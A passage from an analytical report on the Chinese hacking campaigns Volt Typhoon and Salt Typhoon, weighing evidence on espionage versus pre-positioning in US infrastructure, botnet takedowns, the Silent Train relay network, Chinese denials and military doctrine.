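Unlike its predecessor, the 2026 assessment mentions neither Volt Typhoon nor Salt Typhoon. BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* criticised this omission for understating the urgency of the threat. A review in The National Interest (2026), an American foreign-policy magazine, praised the overall analysis of cyber threats but complained that it hedged on specific ongoing operations. OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* defended the restraint, arguing that the conclusions come from large volumes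 of classified material. The agencies wrote that the pre-positioning was continuing, so the missing names are poor evidence that they changed their minds.

### Other explanations

If a military wanted only to map a rival's power grid, either to understand it or to choose missile targets, that would not explain why Volt Typhoon returned for fresh passwords. Substation layouts change slowly, so an intruder could copy the diagrams and leave. The military would need the diagrams in a war but not the computer access. Mapping would, however, explain the theft of technical documents, and it fits Microsoft's early view that the group intended to spy.

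The group may simply have taken whatever access was easy to get. Easterly told the House committee that the hackers had exploited very basic flaws and that "we've made it easy on them". CISA found that some victims were small organisations with limited security. China also has enough hackers to collect access widely. Wray said they would outnumber the FBI's cyber agents and analysts by at least 50 to one even if all of those agents and analysts worked only on China. With that many people, China could break into every poorly secured network it found and decide later which access to keep.

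Volt Typhoon adapted its methods to each victim and spent months exploring some networks. It also used zero-days, which lose much of their value once defenders discover them. The agencies noted that some of the small victims provide critical services to larger organisations or important locations. Ease of entry doesn't explain why the group spent time looking for a way into the equipment, though it may explain why it was in one utility and not its neighbour.

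The hardest alternative to rule out is that China wants the option to disrupt infrastructure but has no plan to use it. Intruders would steal the same passwords and return at similar intervals in either case. A rehearsal, a list of targets with attack times, or a brief test on live equipment would help distinguish the two. The published accounts of Volt Typhoon contain none of these, although Dragos's report that hackers studied what would make a pipeline shut down comes close.

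The agencies' evidence supports the conclusion that China intends to be able to disrupt infrastructure, which is different from having decided to disrupt it. The difference hardly matters to a utility, which has to remove the intruder either way. It matters more to anyone trying to predict what China will do, since a government may keep that ability for decades and never use it.

Some private analysts agree with the agencies. *Forecasting Typhoons*, an analysis by Dataminr, which sells risk alerts, describes Volt Typhoon as a preparatory actor because the group has concentrated on infrastructure and shown no obvious interest in collecting intelligence. This argument relies on the same observation as the agencies' argument, so it adds little independent support.

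### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon's intrusions are a clear example of Chinese espionage. Analysts generally believe that the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, runs the group. Chinese diplomats have rejected the accusations. The group's intrusions into American telecommunications companies became public in September 2024, when US officials said the campaign had probably been under way for one to two years.

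By the end of 2024 officials had counted nine American victims, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile. Lumen, whose researchers had exposed one of Volt Typhoon's relay networks, was another. The hackers obtained the times, phone numbers and internet addresses from call and text records for more than a million users, most of them around Washington. They also obtained recordings of some prominent people's calls. Their reported targets included the phones of Donald Trump, JD Vance and staff on Kamala Harris's presidential campaign.

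They also reached the systems that telecommunications companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. A foreign intelligence service could use these to learn which of its own agents the Americans were watching. In August 2025 the FBI said that the group had hacked at least 200 companies in 80 countries. GovConExec's *NSA, Allied Partners Detail China-Backed Cyberattacks on Critical Networks* describes a joint warning that agencies from 13 countries issued that month about Chinese campaigns to gain long-term access to telecommunications, government and military networks. The agencies said that data from telecommunications, hotel and transport companies allowed Chinese intelligence to follow people's communications and movements around the world.

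The case that Salt Typhoon was espionage rests on what the hackers took. The recordings and call records were immediately useful to an intelligence service, and many of the people affected were of obvious interest to it. With Volt Typhoon, investigators had to base much of their conclusion on what the intruders left alone. This evidence is weaker because an unrecorded theft would undermine it.

Salt Typhoon could probably also use its access for disruption. To keep that access, the group changed the lists that determine which computers may connect to a router, switched on remote-login services and built hidden tunnels through the equipment. An intruder with that much control over a carrier's main routers could also erase their settings or misdirect traffic, cutting off telephone and internet service for many customers. Engineers would then have to restore the equipment, possibly while the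 intruder still had access.

Recorded Future (2026), an American threat-intelligence company that calls Salt Typhoon "RedMike", said the group was quietly holding telecommunications access for its intelligence value while remaining ready to change course quickly. The company called this "pre-positioning", although the group was already using the access for spying. ODNI distinguished between the purposes of Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon in 2025 but cited both as evidence of China's growing ability to compromise American infrastructure. CISA also discusses the two groups' tactics and targeting together on its web page about Chinese threats.

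The labels "espionage" and "pre-positioning" therefore describe how each group has behaved so far, but China could use the access in other ways. For example, a group that keeps a utility's passwords for use in a war could also read the utility's email in the meantime.

### Secret evidence and institutional interests

In his written statement, Wray gave some indication of what the secret evidence contains. He said the FBI watches foreign hackers' activity as it crosses the internet and can tell whether they are only researching a potential victim or have already broken in. It does so under Section 702, a law that allows US agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. In the second half of 2023, Section 702 collection supplied 97% of the FBI's raw technical reporting on malicious hackers.

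Intelligence of this kind can show whom the hackers are targeting and when they connect, but it would not usually reveal why their superiors gave them the task. The agencies may also have intercepted orders or recruited a source in the Chinese military, but they haven't disclosed anything like that. Outsiders cannot tell whether the secret material settles the question of intent or only adds cases of the same behaviour.

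The officials who presented the finding also had requests before Congress, and an alarming account of Chinese intentions helped their case. In the same statement, Wray defended Section 702, which was due for renewal that spring, and an additional $63 million for the FBI's cyber work. He warned that budget cuts would weaken the bureau's response to China. Easterly asked for a law making software companies liable for defective products, and for the authority and resources her agency needed.

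That is a reason to examine their wording closely, but it doesn't make the finding false. Joyce had left government when he testified and no longer had an agency's budget to defend, though he had helped lead the work he was describing. Intelligence agencies under Trump also repeated in 2025 and 2026 what officials had said under Biden. Neither Joyce's testimony nor the later statements are independent confirmation, because they came from the same agencies' work with the same secret material.

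An outside review with access to that material would be more informative. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and private-sector experts, never published one on Volt Typhoon. It had published a review of the 2023 theft of State Department emails and was investigating Salt Typhoon when the Trump administration dismissed all its members.

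## What network monitoring shows about takedowns and return

In 2023 and early 2024, the United States and its allies published Volt Typhoon's methods, told victims to reset their passwords and took apart the network of hijacked routers the group was hiding behind. The best public evidence of what happened next comes from Black Lotus Labs, the research team at Lumen, the US internet carrier that discovered the network. The team found that the group kept breaking into American networks after its exposure. It is much less clear whether the group also kept the access it already had.

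### What an internet carrier can see

A carrier moves traffic between other organisations' networks and keeps records of it. A typical record lists the addresses of the two computers, the time, the type of connection and the amount of data, but not the data itself, which is usually encrypted. Lumen collects its records inside a global internet backbone, the long-distance part of the internet, so its researchers can study hijacked devices whose owners haven't noticed anything wrong.

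Researchers can map a relay network by starting from a known address, such as a server that sends commands to hijacked routers, and listing the devices that have exchanged traffic with it. If most of these are the same few models of router, they are probably relays. The researchers can then look at where the relays connected next. If that was a water company's remote-login page, they can warn the company. Lumen can also null-route an address, which means its equipment discards any traffic sent there. The hackers' server keeps running, but nothing can reach it across Lumen's network.

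A carrier might see that a relay stayed connected to a company for four hours, but not whether the person at the other end copied files, changed settings or failed to log in. Investigations that followed Black Lotus Labs' warnings to victims showed it which flaws the hackers were exploiting. Lumen also sees only the traffic that crosses its own network.

An unused stolen password produces no traffic, so network monitoring is much better at finding new break-ins than at finding the dormant access that worried the agencies most.

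### The removal of the KV botnet

A botnet is a set of hijacked devices under one operator's control. The KV botnet consisted mostly of Cisco and Netgear routers, according to The Washington Times (2026), and many were so old that their makers no longer issued security updates. Lostri dates the botnet's first known activity to February 2022, almost two years before its removal. The operators used one part, the KV cluster, for manual work against valuable targets and another, JDY, to scan the internet for possible targets.

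The FBI obtained its first warrant against the botnet on 6 December 2023. Lumen believes the FBI then sent the hijacked devices commands that deleted the malware and made reinfection harder. The malware existed only in the devices' memory, so an owner could also have removed it by restarting the device. The hackers would then have had to break in again.

The operators tried to do this on a large scale. The botnet had previously averaged just over 100 exploited devices a month. On 8 December they worked for eight hours without a break, and the next day for about ten. By 11 December their server had contacted 3,045 devices, including about a third of all the Netgear ProSAFE firewalls on the internet. Lumen concluded that the operators had probably been monitoring their network and noticed it going offline.

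The attempt to reinfect the devices failed. Lumen counted a device as reinfected if it had contact with the server on more than one day, and only 630 of the 3,045 devices (21%) did. Lumen blocked the KV cluster's known servers on 12 December and a backup set on 8 January. It saw no new control servers in January and judged the cluster inert.

But the FBI had removed only the group's route to its victims. An administrator's stolen password for a utility's VPN works from any address the VPN accepts, so the group needed only a different set of relays to keep using it.

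The operators also had replacements running before the FBI acted. One backup server came into use on 5 December, the day before the warrant. Black Lotus Labs' *Silent Train* (2026) dates the first consistent activity on a separate relay system to November 2023.

### JDY's recovery

JDY declined while its operators were trying to save the KV cluster. Its control servers went quiet for about 15 days, and the number of devices reporting to them fell from around 1,500 to around 650 in mid-January 2024. In June 2026 Black Lotus Labs announced that the number had passed 1,500 again. Its *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation* describes this as more than a doubling since the takedown. The botnet had more than doubled from its low point, which made it about as large as it was before the FBI intervened.

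However, the new JDY includes devices from at least seven manufacturers, while the old one used just two models of Cisco router. A security update for any one model would therefore remove a smaller share of the new network.

Each hijacked device in JDY requests a list of addresses from a central server, tests which services respond at those addresses, records how each service identifies itself and sends the results back. The device does not break into anything, but someone who already knows which organisations use a certain firewall can attack them as soon as a flaw in it becomes public, before they install the update. Black Lotus Labs saw JDY's scans of Fortinet equipment increase immediately after a new flaw was disclosed. Most of the addresses JDY scanned belonged to the US military and associated organisations.

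With this information, a group can get back into a network even if it has kept no access. But JDY probably serves several Chinese groups, and the researchers link it to those groups through its past connection to the KV botnet and its choice of targets. JDY's recovery is therefore only indirect evidence about Volt Typhoon.

### How Silent Train works

Black Lotus Labs attributes a relay system it calls Silent Train to Volt Typhoon itself. It followed the system for three years before publishing its findings in October 2026. An operator's connection starts on a rented server outside the United States, passes through hijacked home and office devices in other countries, and leaves through a hijacked device inside the United States. Security software that flags foreign addresses therefore does not react. In later operations the last device was usually a Netgear Orbi home router, according to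 *Reputation Radar #18* (2026), a bulletin from Reput.io, a company that rates the trustworthiness of internet addresses.

The operators built these chains as needed. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, told Kapko that the operators could assemble a new chain from different devices in under two minutes and that sessions lasted about four hours on average. Many sessions ended within ten minutes. Afterwards the operators removed their tools and settings from the devices. Zetter (2026) reports in *Silent Train* that they used each chain to enter a single target and then discarded it. If they returned to the same target later, they built another.

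Lumen could block the KV botnet's central servers and the FBI could clean its infected devices, but Silent Train keeps neither servers nor devices for long. Horka put the number of devices in use at any one moment at "effectively close to zero" and said there was no single network to take down. The group still chose its devices carefully, reserving particular models for particular positions in the chain and testing new ones abroad before using them in the United States. More recently, it also kept some company equipment, such as Fortinet firewalls, as relays for one to three months.

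Horka's team counted more than 27 types of device that the group had exploited in these operations. The count includes management software and login systems as well as routers, so it seems to cover both targets and relays.

The operators worked Monday to Friday between 09:00 and 22:00 Chinese time, roughly early evening to early morning in California. CISA had reported that at some victims the intruders may have used stolen passwords only during the victims' working hours, which is hard to reconcile with that schedule for victims in California. Perhaps the group takes more care over timing when posing as an employee than when exploiting a software flaw.

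### What the group did with the new relays

Volt Typhoon used Silent Train to exploit at least four zero-days, and probably a fifth, in products that organisations use to manage other machines. Zorz (2026), in *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network*, lists them:

| Product | What it manages | When the flaw became public |
|---|---|---|
| Versa Director | Connections between an organisation's sites | August 2024 |
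| N-able N-central | Customers' computers, on behalf of IT service companies | August 2025 |
| Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN | Connections between an organisation's sites | February 2026 |
| VeloCloud Orchestrator | Connections between an organisation's sites | 2026 |
| Quest KACE (probable) | An organisation's computers and other devices | Flaw not identified |

Administrators use these management products to change settings on hundreds or thousands of machines at once. An intruder who starts there doesn't have to search one machine after another for passwords, and leaves fewer traces. This could be a much quicker route towards the OT than the nine-month one at the water utility in CISA's advisory, although the intruder would still have to learn which equipment to disrupt and how.

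Investigators at the victim organizations found stolen passwords and web shells that existed only in memory. In several cases the intruders had erased or altered logs. A web shell in memory normally disappears when the machine restarts, so stolen passwords are more useful for keeping access for years.

Lumen warned hundreds of victims over the three years, including telecommunications companies, defence contractors, satellite operators, universities with military links, and water, energy and rail companies. This running total doesn't measure how many networks the group could enter on any given day. Some of the victims may be among the roughly 200 that the FBI had counted by November 2023. But Horka said the observations were not a complete census.

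Hawaii, California and Texas were the most frequent locations. Guam, which featured prominently in Microsoft's first report, was not among them. The group may have changed its priorities, but the list probably also depends on where Lumen has customers and cables.

The findings also mean it is no longer safe to say that the group as a whole shows little interest in stealing information. The agencies had argued in 2024 that the intruders took little except passwords, but Horka told Zetter that the hackers had copied documents about military operations and the structure of networks. He thought they were combining espionage with pre-positioning. The victims in his findings included defence contractors and satellite companies, which have more secrets than a small water company, so both accounts could be accurate for the networks they cover.

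### Contractors and shared networks

Other Chinese groups use relay networks too, and private companies supply at least some of them. In April 2026, agencies from ten countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan, issued a joint warning about these covert networks. It covered the KV botnet and Raptor Train, a much larger botnet that infected more than 200,000 devices worldwide.

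A Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, controlled the Raptor Train botnet, which a group called Flax Typhoon used. Raptor Train operated from May 2020 until American authorities disrupted it in September 2024. Black Lotus Labs had suspected that the botnet's operators were saving for later its ability to flood targets with traffic.

Brett Leatherman, the FBI's assistant director for cyber, later described the takedown at a New York conference covered in The Record's July 2025 article *NSA*. The FBI first redirected the hijacked devices to its own servers. The company, apparently unaware that it was fighting the FBI, flooded those servers with traffic and regained control of the devices. The two sides fought over the botnet for a weekend. When the FBI put up a web page identifying itself, the operators destroyed their own infrastructure.

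Integrity Technology Group's customers may have kept hacking after the takedown. In October 2026 agencies from seven countries published the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), which warns about hackers the company has enabled. The hackers use botnets and scanning tools to steal data from organisations including American infrastructure operators. However, the software flaws the agencies list date from 2014 to 2023, so some of this activity may predate the takedown.

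In August 2026 the US Justice Department and the FBI seized the internet domains behind QScan and QTRouter (Daws, 2026, *US seizes domains for Chinese QScan and QTRouter hacking tools*). The tools belonged to QTFY, an operation used by a Chinese state-sponsored group other than Volt Typhoon. *FBI Disrupts China-Linked QTFY Infrastructure Used to Steal Data From U.S. Organizations* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the purpose as espionage against critical infrastructure and other sectors.

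QTFY resembles a commercial service. Operators and customers connect to a relay network through QTRouter, a preconfigured physical device. QTProxy lets them choose ready-made relays or design their own route to a target. Black Lotus Labs' *The infrastructure quartermaster* describes QTFY as a supplier to Chinese espionage operators, who don't have to build or maintain relays themselves. A hacking team with such a supplier could lose one network and move to another without learning new skills.

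There is no public evidence that QTFY supplied Volt Typhoon. Kristina Walter, an NSA official, suggested at the New York conference that companies had taken part in the campaign, saying that the Chinese government had to "yell at their companies" for sloppy work. Silent Train's strict rules about which device goes where suggest a small team under close control, but that team could just as easily belong to a company as to a military unit.

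At least one other group has made the same change as Volt Typhoon. Horka's *Lilac Typhoon Aboard the Indigo Train* describes hackers who had long relied on a network of compromised modems and routers, then moved to chains of devices on which they install no malware. This suggests that defenders will need to detect such chains when other groups use them, too.

### Did the campaign fail?

Walter, who directed the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, told the same conference that Volt Typhoon had tried to stay hidden in American networks for a very long time and that "they really failed". She said that the NSA, the FBI and private companies had found the hackers, worked out how they used legitimate passwords and taught everyone else to search for them. After the February 2024 advisory, infrastructure owners told the agencies that they had found the group and needed help.

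Those calls are good evidence that the group lost some of its access because it was exposed. They don't show what happened at organisations that never searched, or that searched and missed the group, and Walter gave no figures. Her own centre had also led part of the work she was praising.

Leatherman made a more limited claim, that publicity had forced the hackers to pull back and adapt, and had made some of their methods unsafe to use. He added that the United States was never going to dismantle the Chinese Communist Party's hacking apparatus.

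The 2026 findings support much of what Leatherman said. The KV cluster never returned, and the group depended more heavily on Silent Train after losing it. Silent Train was already active before the takedown, so exposure did not necessarily cause the change. But Silent Train appeared six months after Microsoft and the Five Eyes first publicly described the group, and that earlier publicity may have played a part.

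The evidence supports Walter's claim less well. When she spoke in July 2025, Black Lotus Labs had been watching Silent Train for about 20 months and helping government agencies respond to it, so the NSA probably knew that the group was still active. Three of the four confirmed zero-days became public after her speech. She may have meant only that the group had failed to stay hidden in the networks it entered before 2024, which could be true. But her claim was wrong if she meant that China could no longer get into American infrastructure.

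Ferren and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in September 2026, a month before Lumen published its findings on Silent Train. They wrote that American cyber operations had disrupted individual Chinese campaigns but had "not meaningfully degraded Beijing's capacity". They still want more court-authorised takedowns, to make hacking more expensive for China. An earlier article, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat*, attributes the problem to the number of suppliers. If the United States dismantles one group's infrastructure, the work moves to another provider, and dozens of contractors remain.

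The record of individual networks only partly supports the article's argument that China can also rebuild faster than American operators can disrupt. The KV operators failed to rebuild despite working long days, and more than two years passed before the researchers reported JDY back at its old size. Volt Typhoon recovered quickly because it was already using a second system when it lost the first. Whether the group rebuilds or switches to another system makes little difference to a victim, but it matters for policy because a takedown that hit both systems at once might have interrupted the group for longer.

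### Keeping a foothold and getting back in

A group with access to a network in 2026 may have kept access it gained years ago, or it may have been removed and broken in again. Lumen's data strongly support the second explanation, because they show three years of new intrusions, through new relay chains and newly discovered flaws, into the kinds of organisations Volt Typhoon had always chosen.

There is less evidence of long-term access, and the main examples, CISA's five-year cases and the Littleton intrusion, predate the February 2024 advisory. Nobody has published a case in which access gained before the advisory still worked long after it.

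Some newer evidence suggests longer stays. Horka said that the hackers were collecting passwords that could give them long-term access. Zorz also reported that researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research arm, found malware called KeyDrift on Cisco controllers, where it provides persistent access and copies encryption keys. Talos attributes it to a group whose infrastructure overlaps considerably with Silent Train, but tracks that group under a separate name. The malware's ability to provide persistent access doesn't show that it survived for years.

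The group may still have wanted long-term access even though its sessions were short. An intruder who logs in for ten minutes and copies the current passwords has renewed their access, but the carrier records only a brief visit. If the same intruder returned six months later through a different chain, Lumen might not be able to tell whether they had used a copied password or exploited a new flaw.

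An example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of access combine. If a foothold has a 90% chance of surviving each quarter, the chance that it still works after three years is 0.9 to the twelfth power, or about 28%. If a group that has lost its foothold has a 70% chance of getting back in when it needs to, its total chance of having access is 28% plus 70% of the remaining 72%, or about 78%. A group could therefore lose most of its old footholds and still be able to enter most of its targets. Walter was talking about the chance that a foothold survives, while Ferren and colleagues were talking about something closer to the total chance of access.

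The one drawback of getting back in, compared with keeping access, is the time it takes. A group starting from nothing after a war began might need months. But a group that has lost its access and still has the diagrams and configuration files it copied earlier is in a much better position than a newcomer.

The resources needed for each return also matter, and Volt Typhoon has used at least four zero-days in these campaigns. Ferren and colleagues warned that AI models can now find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can fix them, although defenders can use the same models to strengthen their software. In December 2026 the press reported that suspected China-linked hackers had used an AI attack tool. One report is not enough to measure how much effort such tools save. But if they make new flaws easy to find, a state loses less when a victim removes its hackers from a network, and it has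 less reason to protect any single foothold.

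## What Chinese officials, military writings and leaked documents say

Almost all the evidence about Volt Typhoon's purpose comes from its victims and from the governments and companies that track it. The material from the Chinese side consists of public denials, a private remark that American officials took as an admission, military writings that mostly predate the campaign, and leaked files about a system for rehearsing attacks on foreign infrastructure.

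### Public denials and counter-charges

China's foreign ministry answers most hacking accusations in similar words. In July 2026 the United States and Paraguay reported an intrusion into Paraguayan government systems and linked it to China. Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian replied that China opposes hacking and combats it in accordance with the law, and that Washington was using cybersecurity as an excuse to smear China, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. using "cybersecurity" to smear China* (2026).

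Chinese officials have also offered a rival explanation for Volt Typhoon, that the hackers were probably criminals. The National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC), a Chinese state agency, and two partners argued this in *Volt Typhoon* (2024), published on 15 April. The foreign ministry adopted the conclusion the same day, according to the state-run Global Times.

CVERC's analysts took 29 files that Microsoft and the Five Eyes agencies had linked to the group and found 13 of them on VirusTotal, a Google service that scans suspicious files. VirusTotal connected these 13 with five internet addresses. The same five addresses appeared in a report by ThreatMon, a US security company, about the ransomware gang Dark Power.

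The connection is weak because many unrelated programs can contact the same address, and CVERC found numerous other attacks linked to the five addresses. Dark Power also seeks money, while none of Volt Typhoon's known victims has reported a ransom demand. CVERC was right, though, that Microsoft and the Five Eyes had not publicly explained how they traced Volt Typhoon to China.

CVERC suggested that US agencies invented the threat to get more money. It pointed out that the agency heads testified to Congress on 31 January 2024, days before the deadline for the president's budget request, and that the request included a $103 million increase for CISA, bringing its budget to $3 billion. Chinese officials made the same argument privately to Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador-at-large for cyberspace. The agency heads did ask for money, but they would also have needed it if the threat were real.

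In a second report, in July 2024, CVERC alleged that US intelligence had made ThreatMon alter its publication on Dark Power. ThreatMon said that CVERC had completely mischaracterised the changes, according to The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims*. The CVERC report also misnamed a Chinese university as the "Northwestern Pyrotechnical University". Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the US security company SentinelOne, told The Record that propagandists at the Global Times might have helped to write the report.

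By October the explanation had changed again. CVERC's *Volt Typhoon III* (2024) described the affair as a "false flag" operation, in which American agencies disguise their own activity as another country's. Its main evidence was Marble, an American toolkit that can hide the origin of a program and insert text in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Persian or Arabic. Marble shows that US agencies could disguise malware, but it doesn't explain Volt Typhoon, whose operators mostly sign in with stolen passwords and use programs already on the network.

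CVERC also accused the United States of pre-positioning, citing secret NSA documents in which the agency used the term "pre-position" for planting back doors in network equipment on its way to foreign customers. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Lin accused the NSA of preparing to disrupt China's National Time Service Center. The Ministry of State Security had said in October 2025 that the NSA had broken into the center. According to Lin, Washington has never responded.

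China's general charge against the United States is plausible. In 2012 President Obama signed a secret directive, leaked by Edward Snowden the next year, that told agencies to identify foreign targets and maintain the ability to attack them. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) found that the directive's drafters understood how long it takes to gain the necessary access. But American preparations are not evidence that China has made none, and they may even have given China a reason to copy them.

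SentinelOne's analysts thought the October report had aims besides clearing China's name. In *China’s Influence Ops*, they connected it with efforts to weaken American support for Section 702 surveillance, remove Microsoft products from Chinese government offices and distract Europeans from recent Chinese spying.

### The Geneva meeting

The only reported departure from these denials came in private. About a dozen American and Chinese representatives met for half a day in Geneva in December 2024, according to the *Wall Street Journal* article *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (April 2025). Fick led the meeting.

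The Americans told their counterparts that China did not seem to understand how dangerous pre-positioning in civilian infrastructure was, or how strongly Washington would regard it as an act of war. They also wanted to convey that they doubted Xi Jinping and other Chinese leaders knew everything the hackers were doing. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at the Chinese foreign ministry, then indicated that the intrusions resulted from American military support for Taiwan.

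Neither Wang nor his colleagues said directly that China was responsible. A former US official told the *Journal* that the remarks were indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but that most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. The *Journal*'s sources for the meeting were all anonymous, and neither government has published a transcript. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not answer specific questions about the meeting.

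Some later accounts left out the uncertainty. For example, SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* reported that Chinese officials had "confirmed" the attacks. The security expert Bruce Schneier stayed closer to the original in titling his summary *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (2025).

Wang may have meant that China broke into the networks because of Taiwan, or only that American policy on Taiwan had damaged relations so badly that Washington should expect trouble. The first reading is more likely because Wang could easily have blamed a criminal gang, an explanation American officials were used to hearing from their Chinese counterparts. Cary told the *Journal* that a Chinese official would probably not acknowledge the intrusions, even privately, without instructions from the top of Xi's government.

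However, a diplomat may know little about the orders that military hackers receive. If Wang was speaking on instructions, his remark is good evidence of what Beijing wanted Washington to believe in late 2024, but weaker evidence of why the hackers entered the networks in 2019 or earlier.

### Infrastructure in Chinese military thinking

A warning of this kind would fit an approach that Chinese strategists developed around 2000, which the political scientist Fiona Cunningham calls strategic substitution in *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham*. A nuclear-armed country that tries to coerce another risks starting a nuclear war. It can threaten to use nuclear weapons first, though the other side may not believe the threat, or build conventional forces strong enough to be sure of winning, which may take decades.

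China chose to threaten escalation with cyberattacks, anti-satellite weapons and accurate conventional missiles, which would leave its opponent to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first. Cunningham traces the choice to 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and President Jiang Zemin told the army to search urgently for more leverage over the United States. Around that time, Chinese military authors wrote that the threat of cyberattack was much more credible than that of nuclear attack.

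Chinese writings and the scholars who study them point to several uses for an attack on infrastructure:

- **Slowing mobilisation.** Singh (2024), in a conference presentation on Chinese military cyber operations, described cyberattacks as a first strike. Electronic warfare and physical attacks would follow, to break up the systems that hold the enemy's forces together. Such an attack works best if the enemy doesn't expect it.
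- **Deterring intervention.** The prospect of heavy costs at home might persuade American leaders to stay out of a war over Taiwan. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official, connected the intrusions with this aim and with China's strategy of "active defense" in a talk at Stanford that CISAC, the university's security research centre, summarised.
- **Applying pressure.** Recorded Future (2022) judged that China's aims in cyber conflict almost certainly include shocking Taiwan's decision-makers and weakening their will to fight. China could use limited attacks, or only the threat of them, for the same purpose without going to war.

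Volt Typhoon's victims include organisations that would suit each of these uses, so the writings don't show which one its operators intended. But Chinese officers were discussing threats to infrastructure long before anyone discovered the group, which makes it less likely that the American agencies interpreted ordinary spying through an idea foreign to the Chinese military.

Buchanan and Cunningham found that Chinese sources on cyber operations are older, scarcer and less authoritative than American ones. The Chinese government does not officially acknowledge that its army can carry out cyberattacks, so scholars depend on textbooks, research papers and military newspapers. These show what officers teach and debate, but not what their commanders have ordered.

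Xi publicly described the basic idea of pre-positioning in a 2016 speech warning about threats to China. He said that an intrusion could lie hidden in a network for years and become active at any time. The remark shows only that he understood how such access works.

Chinese strategists may also have become less confident in cyber weapons. Cunningham said they have studied Russia's disappointing cyberattacks in Ukraine to see whether such attacks are poorly suited to coercion. No serious crisis has yet tested the approach. If China's leaders have come to doubt it, Volt Typhoon may be continuing a plan whose original reasoning they no longer fully accept.

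### A platform for rehearsing attacks

In early 2026, leaked files gave outsiders an unusual look at how Chinese hackers could practise attacks on infrastructure. The specialist blog NetAskari first described the files in *Critical strike*. Outside experts then assessed them for The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure* and were highly confident that they were authentic.

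The leaked files were on an unsecured server, which seems to have collected them from a software developer's infected personal computer. They concern Expedition Cloud, a training platform built by CyberPeace, a Chinese company with close links to the government and military. The customer wanted templates for copying the "real network environments" of China's main opponents in the directions of the South China Sea and Indochina, including their power, energy transmission and transport networks.

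A reconnaissance group begins each exercise by mapping the copied network and looking for ways in. An attack group then uses the map to choose an entry point and a route to the objective. The platform records everything both groups do, so analysts can replay the attack and compare it with other attempts.

Cary explained how practising on a replica of a network could shorten a real attack. Hackers could break into a foreign network, map it and leave, then rehearse on the replica and return already knowing where everything was. If Volt Typhoon works this way, the diagrams and configuration files it copied could still help it attack a utility that had expelled it but kept the same network layout.

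The published reporting does not connect Expedition Cloud with Volt Typhoon, and the opponents in the files are China's neighbours, not the United States. The files do not establish who the customer was. NetAskari concluded that it was the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, because the files refer to public security bodies and include a contact list for one of the ministry's research departments. But the document setting out the customer's requirements has no letterhead or signature, and NetAskari had only photographs of a paper copy. An analyst whom Lostri interviewed about deterring China's cyber operations said that preparing attacks on infrastructure is typically the army's job.

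The platform may also have had more ordinary uses. NetAskari found a design diagram that lists contests between attackers and defenders, individual training and research into software flaws. The Record, however, found no specified role for defenders, which suggests preparation for attacks. Much of the material dates from about 2021 and describes how the platform works. It does not set out the objectives of particular missions or show that anyone used the platform to prepare an attack that later took place.

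The leak is still hard to reconcile with Beijing's claim that it only combats hacking. Cary says it is also the first Chinese-language material foreign analysts have seen that explicitly describes targeting foreign networks. There is no comparable public evidence of a rehearsal for Volt Typhoon's American targets. Yuh-Jye Lee, a Taiwanese security adviser, suggested in February 2026 that operations like Volt Typhoon might themselves be real-world tests (The Record, *China may be rehearsing a digital siege, Taiwan warns*), but the group has not caused any known disruption.

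### Why hide a threat?

A threat can deter only people who know about it. But if China told Washington exactly what it could switch off, utilities could reset their passwords and shut the intruders out. Buchanan and Cunningham added that an intruder who tried to explain its intentions might not be believed.

Keeping the access secret makes sense if China wants it mainly for fighting a war, with any deterrent effect as an added benefit. An attack meant to delay ships and troops doesn't require warning the other side, and secrecy makes it more likely to work.

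China could also deter the United States with a general threat. Even without knowing which utilities Chinese hackers had entered, American leaders would worry if they believed that there were many and that investigators had missed some. US officials spread that belief when they published their findings and told Congress that they had probably seen only the tip of the iceberg. Volt Typhoon lost some of its access because of the publicity, but Washington was left unsure how much remained. It would suit this kind of threat for Beijing to deny everything in public while hinting at responsibility in private, because American leaders would hear the warning and Beijing would not have to answer for the intrusions.

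In a crisis, China could make its threat to US infrastructure more convincing by causing one small failure and leaving the United States to guess what else it could disrupt. China would probably lose the foothold it used but could keep the others. Neither the Chinese writings that scholars have described nor the leaked files show that China plans to do this.

In *All Sides Accept Some Level Of Compromise Of Critical Infrastructure*, the industrial security specialist Peterson explains Volt Typhoon's access without relying on threats. He regards it as a *fait accompli*, an advantage that one side gains in small steps because the other is unwilling to escalate over any of them. In his view, China benefits from being in position, and the United States tolerates some of this because it wants similar access itself.

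The order of events suggests that the access was originally meant for wartime use. The group hid for years, and Beijing's first reported hint about the intrusions came about a year and a half after Microsoft exposed the group, in reply to an American complaint. A government that mainly wanted to deter would have had reason to speak sooner. Beijing may have begun using the access as a warning only after it was partly exposed, though Chinese officials may also have given earlier private warnings that nobody has disclosed.

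Hidden access could also escalate a crisis. If US officials found intruders in an important network when war seemed close, they might not be able to tell spying from preparation for an immediate attack, and might strike first. Buchanan and Cunningham found that Chinese authors recognise how hard it is to tell preparation from attack but don't discuss this risk of escalation. Other scholars have found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation in past conflicts, but none of those conflicts was a military crisis between two great powers with modern cyber forces.

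### Can the United States deter China?

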